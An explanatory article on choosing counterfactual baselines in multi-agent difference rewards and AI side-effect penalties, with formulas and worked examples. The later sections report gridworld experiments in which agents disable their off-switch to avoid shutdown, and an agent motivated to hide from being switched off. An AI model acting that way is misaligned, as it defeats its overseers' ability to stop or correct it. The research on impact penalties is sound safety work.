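# Choosing the counterfactual baseline in difference rewards and in side-effect penalties

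## What is an agent's action compared with?

A counterfactual baseline describes what would have happened if an agent had behaved differently. In multi-agent learning, designers compare the actual outcome with this baseline to estimate how much one agent contributed to the team's result. In AI safety, they use the comparison to estimate how much an agent disturbed its surroundings while doing its job. In both fields, designers must decide what "differently" means. A robot that had not acted might have stood still for one second, stood still all day, carried on as it usually does, or never been deployed.

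### States, actions and doing nothing

Researchers in both fields work mostly with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each time step the world is in some state, which is a complete description of the world, including where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. The agent chooses an action using a rule called its policy, which often involves some randomness. The world then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. Most formulations discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor a little below 1 for every step of delay.

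A no-op is an action that stands for doing nothing during one time step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it more strictly, as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. In the paper's experiments, which use gridworlds (toy environments made of squares), a no-op means the agent stays where it is.

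### Credit within a team

Suppose two robots clear a warehouse together and earn a team reward, written $G$, of 12. Every member of the team receives this same number, so robot A gets 12 whether it did most of the lifting or just got in robot B's way. Moghaddasi (2026) points out in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* that a shared reward is the same for an agent that helped, one that duplicated a teammate's work and one that achieved nothing.

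In larger groups, it is harder for an agent to learn from the team reward how much its own action contributed. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, described this as a signal-to-noise problem: so many other processes affect the team reward that an agent cannot discern its own contribution. Their example of a minor part of a huge system is a "John Doe" of Peoria, Illinois. If his pay were proportional to the gross domestic product of the United States, he would learn nothing from it about whether he had a good week.

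The remedy is to ask what the team would have earned without the agent. If the warehouse job brings in only 7 when robot A stands idle, then A's credit is 12 − 7 = 5. In general, the difference reward for agent $i$ is

$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i}, c_i)$$

where $a$ is the joint action (the list of what every agent did), $a_{-i}$ is the same list with agent $i$'s entry taken out, and $c_i$ is the replacement action put in its place. The state of the world is the same in both terms, so the formula leaves it out. For robot A the replacement action was a no-op. It need not be.

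The credits do not have to add up to the team reward. If the team earns 9 with robot B idle, B's credit is 3, and the two credits add up to 8, less than the team reward of 12, because the robots partly duplicate each other's work. This is acceptable because each credit is meant to measure one robot's effect given what the other did.

The formula was attractive for two reasons. First, its second term does not contain agent $i$'s own action, so with the other agents' actions held fixed, any change of action that raises $D_i$ also raises $G$ (the reward is "factored"). Second, *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* says that the subtraction removes much of the noise from other agents' activity. This improves "learnability", which is how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own actions compared with the actions of others.

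Difference rewards can substantially improve on a shared reward. Moghaddasi trained eight simulated firefighting agents with one learning algorithm and varied only the reward. The agents ended with a burn score of 26.6% under the shared reward and 20.9% under difference rewards. This score is the burning time of each patch of the map, capped and averaged, so lower is better. To compute each agent's credit, Moghaddasi restored the simulator and replayed the same moment with the same random spread of fire, deleting only the water or firebreak that agent had laid down and keeping its movement. Even a plain "without the agent" baseline therefore involves choosing which part of the agent to remove.

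### Charging for side effects

Side-effect penalties address a different problem, which is that a reward can leave out things the designer cares about. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room. The reward doesn't cover the vase on the shortest path, so the robot knocks it over. The designer could add terms for vases, lamps and the cat, but the list would never be complete. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) connects this to the frame problem of early AI research, where one has to specify everything that should stay the same as well as what should change.

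A side-effect penalty, also known as impact regularization, replaces the endless list with one general charge for changing things. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that actually follows. The baseline state $s'_{t+1}$ is the state the world would have been in under whichever alternative the designer chose. The deviation measure $d$ measures the difference between these two states, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference counts against the task reward.

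Weighting the side-effect penalty by $\beta$ lets an agent take an irreversible action when the task reward is large enough. Krakovna and colleagues compare walking past a vase with cooking an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A hard rule against irreversible acts would forbid the omelette. With a penalty, breaking the vase isn't worthwhile because it saves only a second or two, but breaking the eggs is, because the omelette earns a large task reward. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) had earlier proposed an objective of the same form, $U = u - \mu R$, in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They put an upper bound on the task utility $u$ but none on the impact penalty $R$, so that no success at the task could outweigh unlimited disruption.

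Krakovna and colleagues' most useful step was to separate the penalty into two design choices, the baseline and the deviation measure, that a designer can vary independently. This let them blame the baseline for interference (stopping changes the agent did not cause) and offsetting (undoing the agent's own earlier work), and the deviation measure for failing to distinguish small damage from large.

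The difference reward also splits into a baseline and a deviation measure, though there is little reason to separate them. The baseline is the replacement action, and the deviation measure is the subtraction of one value of $G$ from another. Subtraction is enough because $G$ is the team reward, which is what the designer cares about. A side-effect penalty covers what the task reward leaves out, so its designer has no ready-made measure, which is why the measures below took effort to develop.

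### Three deviation measures

**Unreachability** is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The best policy counts. Unreachability is then

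$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

Suppose $\gamma_r$ is 0.9 and the robot has pushed a chair aside. If it can restore the baseline in three steps, reachability is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and the deviation is 0.27. If it has smashed a vase, it can never restore the baseline, so reachability is 0 and the deviation is 1.

The penalty cannot exceed 1, and it depends only on whether and how fast the agent can return to one particular state. After breaking the first vase, the agent cannot return at all, so breaking the other ninety-nine adds nothing to the penalty. The same problem arises when a task requires an irreversible step. Once a robot has cracked an egg for an omelette, it can set fire to the kitchen without increasing the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a gridworld where the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box down wedges it in a corner permanently.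 Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer and leaves it movable, but the agent ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact original state. The penalty is 1 either way, so the agent took the shorter route with every baseline they tried.

**Relative reachability** widens the comparison from one state to all of them. It is the average loss, across every state $s$ in the set of possible states $S$, in how reachable that state is:

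$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

If we ignore everything in a room except its two vases, there are four states: both whole, only the first whole, only the second whole, and both broken. All four are reachable from the baseline, where both vases are whole. With $\gamma_r$ set to 1, breaking one vase leaves two of the four states reachable, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking the second leaves one, so the deviation rises to 0.75. Unreachability would have been 1 after each breakage.

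Relative reachability penalizes breaking two vases more than breaking one, but the penalty is not proportional to the number broken. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking $k$ of them gives a deviation of $1 - 2^{-k}$, so the first adds 0.5, the tenth adds about 0.001, and later ones add almost nothing.

**Attainable utility** swaps states for goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed to pick $n$ auxiliary reward functions, which can be quite unrelated to the task, and to measure how far the agent's ability to score well on each of them has shifted. Krakovna and colleagues take the average of these shifts:

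$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big|V_j(s_t) - V_j(s'_t)\big|$$

where $V_j(s)$ is the most discounted reward that an agent could collect from state $s$ if the $j$-th auxiliary reward were its goal. Give the hundred-vase room a hundred auxiliary goals, one per vase, each worth 1 while that vase can still be whole and 0 otherwise. Now one breakage costs 0.01 and a hundred cost 1. This tidy result comes from a tidy set of goals, of course, and a designer who could list every vase would hardly need the method. Turner and colleagues therefore drew their auxiliary rewards at random, and in their gridworlds as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour.

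Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while attainable utility also penalizes gains in ability, because of the absolute value in its formula. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind. Suppose that doing nothing would lead to a human switching the agent off. An agent that hides in the factory can then pursue almost any goal better than it could in the baseline, where it is off, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding.

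Relative reachability and attainable utility are still closely related. Krakovna and colleagues write both as a weighted sum of value differences. Lindner and colleagues point out that practical implementations of attainable utility have used goals of reaching a particular state, so they resemble a sample from relative reachability.

### Where the baselines came from

Difference rewards predate side-effect penalties by almost two decades. Wolpert and Tumer, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, introduced them in 1999 under the name wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would be had he never been born. To remove an agent, they take the recorded history of the whole system, set every part that the agent affected to zero, and evaluate $G$ on the result. They do not work out how events would have unfolded without the agent, so the resulting history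 may be physically impossible. They considered this approach a strength because the designer needs to know only $G$ and what happened, not how the system works.

Later definitions are more modest. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, replace only the agent's own move, with a fixed one chosen from the moves open to it. The same paper describes aristocrat utility, which compares the agent's action with an average over its possible actions. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, write that average with the agent's current policy supplying the weights:

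$$D_i = G(a) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b)\, G(a_{-i}, b)$$

where $b$ runs over agent $i$'s possible actions and $\pi_i(b)$ is the probability that its policy picks $b$. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), a widely used method from 2018, keeps this policy-average baseline and puts a learned prediction of the team's long-run return in place of $G$.

*Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2026) draws the replacement action from the agent's past experience, for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) subtracts a counterfactual reward that does not depend on the agent's own action. D++, an earlier method that Moghaddasi summarises, adds imagined copies of the agent instead of removing it. It is for tasks that give a reward only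 when several agents act together, where removing one agent often changes nothing.

On the safety side, Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, in a 2017 paper whose title page is dated 2015, is the world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They then compare the world given that the signal arrived with the world given that it did not. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability and separated the choice of baseline from the choice of deviation measure. Turner and colleagues added attainable utility and the stepwise inaction baseline in 2019, and a later version of the 2018 paper adopted a variant of that baseline. The attainable utility penalty is still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*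 (2026) restates it with a designated "baseline action" in place of Turner and colleagues' no-op.

Two more works add entries to the table. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) allows any chosen policy to define the default course of events. In a 2020 forum post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna (posting as Vika) proposes restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. Two more candidates came from the discussion below the post.

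| Baseline | What stands in for the agent's actual behaviour | Field and source |
|---|---|---|
| Everything affected set to zero | The recorded history with all traces of the agent blanked out | Credit: Wolpert and Tumer |
| Fixed replacement action | One preset move, possibly a no-op | Credit: Tumer and Wolpert |
| Part of the action removed | The agent's real movement, without the water or firebreak it laid | Credit: Moghaddasi |
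| Policy-average baseline | An average over what the agent's current policy might have done | Credit: Castellini and colleagues |
| Sampled past action | A move drawn at random from the agent's own experience | Credit: Huang |
| Added copies (D++) | The same team with imagined extra copies of the agent | Credit: D++, as summarised by Moghaddasi |
| Starting-state baseline | The world as it was when the agent began | Side effects: Krakovna and colleagues, 2018 |
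| Never switched on | The world in which the start signal failed | Side effects: Armstrong and Levinstein |
| Initial inaction baseline | No-ops at every step since the start | Side effects: Krakovna and colleagues, 2018 |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | The agent's real history, with a no-op in place of its latest action | Side effects: Turner and colleagues |
| Restarted inaction baseline | No-ops since the agent last earned a reward | Side effects: Vika |
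| Default-policy baseline | A chosen reference policy, run from the start | Side effects: Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 |
| Expert-designed policy | A policy that experts know to be safe for the task | Side effects: Lindner and colleagues |
| Less capable trained policy | What a "dumber" agent would do at this step | Side effects: comment on Vika's post |
| Current state | The world just before the action | Side effects: comment on Vika's post |

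"Never switched on" and "initial inaction" are listed separately because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent can change its surroundings just by being there. For example, a robot parked in a doorway blocks it even while doing nothing.

### Paying for a difference, or charging for it

Up to a point, both fields use the baseline for the same purpose, to exclude whatever the agent did not cause. Robot A should not get credit for robot B's lifting or be penalized for a vase that the wind knocked over. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) state explicitly that the default course of events may be bad. It is what would have happened anyway, and using it as a baseline does not imply that it is desirable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a reference point for measuring impact, which is how the side-effects literature uses its baselines, and a reference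 value for judging how well an agent performs.

The two fields use the remainder differently. A difference reward gives it to the agent as reward. This remainder can be negative, so a robot that gets in its partner's way receives negative credit. A side-effect penalty subtracts the remainder from the agent's reward. None of the three deviation measures can be negative, so the agent can at best avoid a penalty.

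A robot that stands idle all day gets a difference reward of exactly 0 if the replacement action is a no-op, and any useful work would earn it more. Its penalty under the stepwise inaction baseline is also exactly 0, but no behaviour can lower that penalty further, so only the task reward gives the robot a reason to move.

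## Does the baseline change the goal or only the learning?

Changing only the baseline in a difference reward affects how easily the agent finds its best action, but not which action is best. In a side-effect penalty, the same change can also alter which action is best. A one-step decision is enough to show both effects.

### Subtracting what the agent cannot change

Hold the other agents' actions $a_{-i}$ fixed. Let $h(a_{-i})$ be any quantity that may depend on what the others do but not on what agent $i$ does, and pay agent $i$ the team reward minus $h$. For any two of its actions, $x$ and $y$:

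$$D_i(x) - D_i(y) = \big[G(x, a_{-i}) - h(a_{-i})\big] - \big[G(y, a_{-i}) - h(a_{-i})\big]$$

$$= G(x, a_{-i}) - G(y, a_{-i})$$

The two $h$ terms cancel when we compare two of the agent's actions, so the actions keep the same ranking and the same differences in reward. The difference reward is the case where $h$ is the team reward when a fixed action replaces the agent's own.

Suppose the warehouse team earns 12 if robot A lifts, 10 if it sweeps and 7 if it stands idle. If the replacement action is idling, A's credits for lifting, sweeping and idling are 5, 3 and 0. If it is sweeping, they are 2, 0 and −3, and if it is lifting, they are 0, −2 and −5. In all three cases, A gets 2 more credit for lifting than for sweeping.

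The result still holds if A doesn't know what robot B is about to do. A then compares averages over B's possible actions, and the average of $h$ is the same whatever A chooses. The proof does require that A's choice not influence the subtracted term. A designer who set the replacement to "slightly slower than whatever A just did" would violate this condition, because the subtracted term would then change with A's action. A policy-average baseline meets the condition, since it doesn't depend on which action the policy picked. The condition is harder to meet over several steps, because an early action can change the situations from which later baselines start.

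### Factored rewards

Wolpert and Tumer proved something more general about which rewards are factored. For a single decision, with $g_i$ as agent $i$'s reward, being factored means

$$\operatorname{sgn}\big[g_i(x, a_{-i}) - g_i(y, a_{-i})\big] = \operatorname{sgn}\big[G(x, a_{-i}) - G(y, a_{-i})\big]$$

for every pair of actions, where sgn is +1, 0 or −1 according to the sign of the bracket. Their first theorem identifies every reward with this property. An agent's reward is factored if and only if it has the form

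$$g_i = \Phi_i\big(a_{-i},\, G(a)\big)$$

where $\Phi_i$ rises whenever $G$ rises. One direction is immediate: if the reward is a rising function of $G$ with the other agents held fixed, the signs must agree. For the other direction, suppose the signs always agree. Two actions that produce the same $G$ must then produce the same reward, so the agent's own action can matter only through $G$. Subtracting a baseline is therefore just one option among many. A designer could also triple the team reward, or multiply it by some positive number that depends on the other agents.

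They prove in their second theorem that wonderful life utility is factored if the designer replaces everything the agent affects with a fixed value, which they call the clamped value. In a single decision, this means replacing only the agent's own action. The utility is factored whatever clamped value the designer chooses.

Under a weaker condition, any change that raises every agent's reward must also raise the team reward, but agents pursuing their own rewards can still hurt the team. Any scheme that divides $G$ into shares satisfies this condition. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of rush-hour traffic. If the team reward is the sum of the drivers' individual rewards for getting home quickly, then anything that helps every driver helps the team. But each driver changes only its own route, and the result is a jam.

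Factoredness is limited because it only concerns one agent changing at a time. Suppose two robots need to move a piano that neither can lift alone. Neither can raise the team reward by itself, so under any factored reward neither has a reason to start. Tumer and Wolpert make this point more generally, noting that when every agent is doing its best given the others, no single change can improve $G$, but a joint change still might. Later work, such as *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), treats factoredness as a matter of degree.

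Researchers still distinguish between changing the goal and changing the learning in reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to speed up training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts methods by what they guarantee about the optimum, and credits a 2014 variant of the difference reward with "equilibrium consistency".

### Signal and noise

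The team reward is itself factored, trivially. If that were all that mattered, nobody would bother subtracting anything. The reason to subtract is learnability, which Wolpert and Tumer define as a ratio of signal to noise. For actions that vary continuously, such as speeds, it is

$$\lambda_i(g_i) = \frac{\lVert \partial g_i / \partial a_i \rVert}{\lVert \partial g_i / \partial a_{-i} \rVert}$$

The ratio divides the signal from the agent's own action by the noise from everyone else's actions. Its value means little by itself, since measuring speed in different units would change it. It is useful for comparing two rewards in the same situation.

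Suppose robots A and B are moving at speeds 3 and 2, and the team reward is the product of their speeds. If A's replacement action is speed $c$, its difference reward is $(3 - c) \times 2$.

| A's reward | Signal | Noise | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Difference reward, $c = 0$ | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Difference reward, $c = 2$ | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Difference reward, $c = 8$ | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |

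In every row, A earns more by going faster, so the goal hasn't changed. But a replacement speed of 0 brings no benefit here, and a replacement speed of 8 makes the reward harder to learn from than the plain team reward.

Wolpert and Tumer's third theorem gives the general formula for the improvement:

$$\frac{\lambda_i(D_i)}{\lambda_i(G)} = \frac{\lVert \partial G(a) / \partial a_{-i} \rVert}{\lVert \partial G(a) / \partial a_{-i} - \partial G(a_{-i}, c_i) / \partial a_{-i} \rVert}$$

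The signal terms cancel because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action. The ratio is large when the other agents affect $G$ in nearly the same way with or without agent $i$, which is typical when agent $i$ is a small part of a big system. For example, what Jane Smith does in Los Angeles affects the gross domestic product in much the same way whatever John Doe does in Peoria, so subtracting the baseline removes almost all of her influence from his reward.

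The replacement action $c_i$ appears in the denominator of this formula, so it can change learnability but not factoredness. Wolpert and Tumer concluded that designers should choose the clamped value that maximizes learnability, but they set it to zero "for simplicity", calling zero the more or less natural choice.

Using zero as the baseline by default can hurt performance. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had 100 simulated agents each choose three of four music formats. The team reward was the agents' total satisfaction, which depended on their tastes, their neighbours' choices and how popular each format was. One version of the difference reward replaced an agent's choice with no formats, much as the Groves mechanism in economics pays people for their marginal contribution. Another replaced it with all four formats and did better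 by more than two orders of magnitude, even though both rewards are factored. The better baseline was represented by zero only because the programmers had encoded each choice as the format left out. If they had encoded the formats chosen instead, zero would have meant no formats, which was the worse baseline.

In general, no reward can both be free of noise and always push the agent in the direction that helps the team. A reward with no noise would have to depend only on the agent's own action. If the robots in the speed example could also run in reverse, at negative speeds, then going faster would help the team when B's speed is positive and hurt it when B's speed is negative. A reward that ignored B would therefore sometimes push A the wrong way.

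### The bar problem

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested these ideas on a version of the El Farol bar problem, an economist's puzzle about people who enjoy a bar only when it isn't too crowded. Each week, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights to attend. If $x_k$ agents come on night $k$, the reward for the whole week is

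$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{7} x_k \, e^{-x_k / c}$$

with $c = 6$. A night is worth most when exactly six agents come, and almost nothing when the bar is packed. There are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold in a week, so the best arrangement is a strange one: six agents on each of six nights, and the other 132 crammed into the seventh.

Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for each of the seven nights. After each week, it moved its estimate for the night it had attended slightly towards the reward it had received. It chose nights at random but favoured those with higher estimates, and its choices became less random over time. The experimenters kept all of this fixed and varied only the reward.

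| Reward scheme | What an agent receives | Factored? | Week's reward in a typical run, week 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform division | An equal share of its night's reward | No | 3.25 |
| Team reward | The whole week's reward, $R$ | Yes | 6.01 |
| Wonderful life | $R$ minus what $R$ would be had it stayed home | Very nearly | 13.05 |

"Very nearly" is there because the wonderful life calculation ignores the small effect of one agent's attendance on the others' choices in later weeks.

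Uniform division fails because it can reward an agent for a move that hurts the group. An agent in the crowd of 132 could raise its share of the reward from almost nothing to $e^{-7/6}$, or about 0.31, by joining a night with six people, so it moves. The move lowers that night's total from 2.21 to 2.18, and the crowd it left is no better off. Under wonderful life, the same move would lower the agent's own reward by about 0.03, so it stays. With uniform division, attendance ended up spread evenly at about 24 a night, and the group's results got worse as learning went on, because the agents learned well enough but their rewards gave them the wrong goal.

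Agents with the team reward had the right goal but learned slowly. Averaged over 50 runs, they reached the best possible result, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the wonderful life reward. In an easier version where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the wonderful life agents. The team reward worked well in small groups, but its performance deteriorated as the number of agents grew, while the wonderful life reward was barely affected.

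Wolpert and Tumer also calculated the learnability advantage directly, for agents spread evenly over the week, and gave it as about 11. Their printed formula is

$$\left| \frac{\sqrt{7}\,(N - 7c)}{(N - 7c)(1 - e^{1/c}) + 7e^{1/c}} \right|$$

With $N = 168$ and $c = 6$, this comes to about 22.9. The figure of 11 is correct for a bar half the size, with $N = 84$ and $c = 3$, so it probably belongs to an earlier set-up. The corrected number strengthens their case, although it describes only one arrangement of the agents and was never a prediction of how many weeks the agents would need. It is the product of two factors. The first is $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.6, and arises because an agent's wonderful life reward depends on one night's attendance instead of seven. The second is about 8.6 and arises because the other agents' influence on that night is almost the same whether this agent comes or not,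 and so mostly cancels.

### Why penalties are different

Now suppose a single agent can bring about one of three outcomes, with task rewards of 0, 5 and 10. The designer subtracts a penalty of 2 per unit of distance from a baseline outcome $b$, so an outcome $x$ earns $x - 2|x - b|$ in total. As before, the agent cannot affect $b$.

| Baseline | Total for outcome 0 | Total for outcome 5 | Total for outcome 10 | Best outcome |
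|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0$ | 0 | −5 | −10 | 0 |
| $b = 5$ | −10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| $b = 10$ | −20 | −5 | 10 | 10 |

Under the penalty $|x - b|$, the best outcome equals the baseline. If the designer rewarded the agent with $x - b$, the best outcome would be 10 for all three baselines, by the proof above. That proof fails for the penalty because $|x - b|$ does not split into one term that depends only on $x$ and another that depends only on $b$.

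The baseline can change the agent's choice only if the penalty is large enough to compete with the task reward. At a penalty rate of 0.5 instead of 2, the agent would choose 10 under every baseline, because each extra unit of task reward would be worth more than the penalty it incurred. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept whichever gave the best behaviour, so they were comparing baselines at weights where the baseline could affect the agent's choice.

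In Wolpert and Tumer's terms, a reward with a working side-effect penalty is intentionally not factored with respect to the task reward. A penalty that always preserved the ranking of actions by task reward would never stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a second.

### The exception: a plain signed difference

The field a baseline comes from is not what decides this. Suppose the designer measures the state of the world with some value $V$ and penalises the plain signed difference between the baseline's value $V_b$ and the actual value. The agent's total is then

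$$r - \beta\,(V_b - V) = r + \beta V - \beta V_b$$

If the agent cannot affect $V_b$, the last term is a constant and can be dropped. This leaves an ordinary reward for raising $V$, which is the same whichever baseline the designer picked.

Penalties in the literature avoid this by applying a function to the difference. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write the general form as a weighted sum of terms $f(V_b - V)$, one for each source of value. Attainable utility uses the absolute value for $f$, and relative reachability uses $\max(V_b - V, 0)$, which counts only losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also counts only losses, against a stepwise inaction baseline.

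What counting losses does is clearest from an identity that Krakovna and colleagues use in their 2020 paper:

$$\max(V_b - V,\, 0) = V_b - \min(V, V_b)$$

After the constant drops out, the agent's reward is $\beta \min(V, V_b)$. The agent gains from raising $V$ up to the baseline $V_b$ but gets nothing for raising it further.

Suppose a robot has to cross a garden with five flowers. Trampling them earns a task reward of 4, and walking around them earns 3. If the robot stops to plant five more flowers, it has no time for the task and earns 0. Let $V$ be the number of flowers at the end, so $V$ is 0, 5 and 10 for the three actions respectively, and let each flower count for 1.

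| Penalty | Best action if $V_b = 0$ | Best action if $V_b = 5$ | Best action if $V_b = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed difference | Plant more | Plant more | Plant more |
| Losses only | Trample | Walk around | Plant more |
| Absolute value | Trample | Walk around | Plant more |

These values of $V_b$ could easily arise in practice. If the bed was bare when the robot started and a neighbour has since planted the five flowers, a starting-state baseline gives 0, and the robot tramples them without penalty. If there were ten flowers at the start and half have wilted, it gives 10, and the robot abandons its errand to tend the bed. A baseline of what would be there now if the robot had done nothing gives 5 in both cases.

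Two papers include both a version without a baseline and a capped one. One is *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), which describes an agent that finishes its task and then leaves the world to others. The version without a baseline adds to the agent's reward the value that the others can expect to get from the final state, which encourages the agent to help them as well as to avoid harming them. The capped version limits each of those values to its level in the starting state, so harm still lowers the agent's reward but extra help doesn't raise it. Removing the baseline changes the goal from "do no harm" to "do as much good as possible", which is much more demanding and depends much more heavily on having the right $V$.

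Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper shows what can go wrong without a baseline. Their basic method rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. If a human is about to eat some food, that will make every future task involving the food impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. Adding a baseline caps the reward for each task at what would have been achievable by default, at least in environments without randomness, so the agent gains nothing by saving the food.

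Absolute-value and losses-only penalties agree throughout the garden table, but they differ when an agent can raise $V$ without hindering its task. Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the agent is shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The agent left the switch alone when the penalty used absolute values, but disabled it when the penalty counted only losses and everything else stayed the same.

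Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments in a similar gridworld gave the same split with the initial inaction baseline. In that baseline the agent ends up switched off and can achieve almost nothing, so the cap is close to zero and staying on does not count as a loss. But with the starting-state baseline, even agents with losses-only penalties left the switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because disabling the switch is irreversible, and so counts as a loss compared with a starting state in which the switch still works. They also point out that absolute values can discourage an agent from making changes that people would welcome.

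## Which action should replace the agent's own in a difference reward?

As the proof in the last section showed, any fixed replacement action leaves the agent's best action unchanged, so the choice mainly affects how clearly the agent can see its own effect. A designer can use a null action, another fixed action, an average over the agent's policy, or an action from the agent's past. To compare them, suppose the two warehouse robots earn these team rewards:

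| | B lifts | B idles |
|---|---|---|
| A lifts | 12 | 9 |
| A sweeps | 10 | 6 |
| A idles | 7 | 0 |

Robot A currently lifts 40% of the time, sweeps 40% and idles 20%. The next table gives its credit for lifting, sweeping and idling, in that order. The noise column gives the squared change in A's credit for each action when B switches, averaged over A's actions and weighted by how often A takes them.

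| Replacement action | Credits when B lifts | Credits when B idles | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (team reward) | 12, 10, 7 | 9, 6, 0 | 19.80 |
| Idling | 5, 3, 0 | 9, 6, 0 | 10.00 |
| Sweeping | 2, 0, −3 | 3, 0, −6 | 2.20 |
| Average over A's policy | 1.8, −0.2, −3.2 | 3, 0, −6 | 2.16 |
| One past action of A's | Depends on the draw | Depends on the draw | 4.82 |

The last row assumes that A's stored history is 20% lifting, 50% sweeping and 30% idling.

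### A null action

If the replacement action $c_i$ is a no-op, the credit is easy to interpret as what A added compared with standing still. Removing A from the team altogether is a different comparison. The credit can also take little computation, as in the bar problem, where an agent needs to know only the attendance on its own night.

The null action removes only half of the noise here because it overcorrects. When B starts lifting, the team reward for A's lifting rises by 3 but the subtracted term rises by 7, so A's credit for lifting falls by 4 even though B is doing something useful.

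Designers have often picked the null action for convenience. In *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures*, Lawson and Wolpert had each agent set one control voltage on a simulated, randomly wired circuit. To compute the agent's difference reward, they replaced its voltage with zero for simplicity, noting that another voltage or an average would keep the same optima. This reward still worked considerably better than a shared reward on circuits with 200 control settings.

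### A fixed action chosen for a clearer signal

Replacing idling with sweeping cuts the noise in the table from 10 to 2.2. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the best fixed replacement in general. After a series of approximations, they arrived at the agent's expected action:

$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i}, \bar a_i), \qquad \bar a_i = \mathbb{E}[a_i]$$

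One experiment compared three replacements in a bar problem with 60 agents, each attending a set number of nights a week, from one to six. The replacements were attending no nights, attending all seven, and attending a fraction of every night, which is the average action if all choices are equally likely. For an agent that goes out once a week, the average is one-seventh of each night. No agent could actually do this, but the reward can still be calculated because its formula accepts fractions.

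The fractional replacement did well in all six versions. Replacing the agent's action with attending every night did badly when agents went out only once or twice, but caught up when they went out six nights. Replacing it with attending no nights did slightly worse as the number of nights rose.

A rough calculation explains most of this. If attendance is fairly even, the remaining noise is proportional to the distance between the agent's real attendance pattern and its replacement. For an agent that goes out on $l$ nights, this distance is $\sqrt{l}$ if the replacement is no nights, $\sqrt{7-l}$ if it is all seven, and $\sqrt{l(7-l)/7}$ if it is the fractional pattern. These values are 1, 2.45 and 0.93 when the agent goes out on one night, and 2.45, 1 and 0.93 when it goes out on six. The fractional pattern is always best, but in these two extreme cases it is only slightly better than the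 next best replacement.

The agents' real choices soon stopped being uniform, so the replacement was only a crude estimate of their average action. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer described this as a deliberate handicap, which they accepted to avoid a problem with using the true average.

### The average over the agent's policy

Aristocrat utility subtracts from the team reward its average over the agent's possible actions, weighted by the agent's policy, rather than the team reward at an average action. When B lifts, the average for robot A is 0.4 × 12 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 10.2, so A's credit for lifting is 12 − 10.2 = 1.8.

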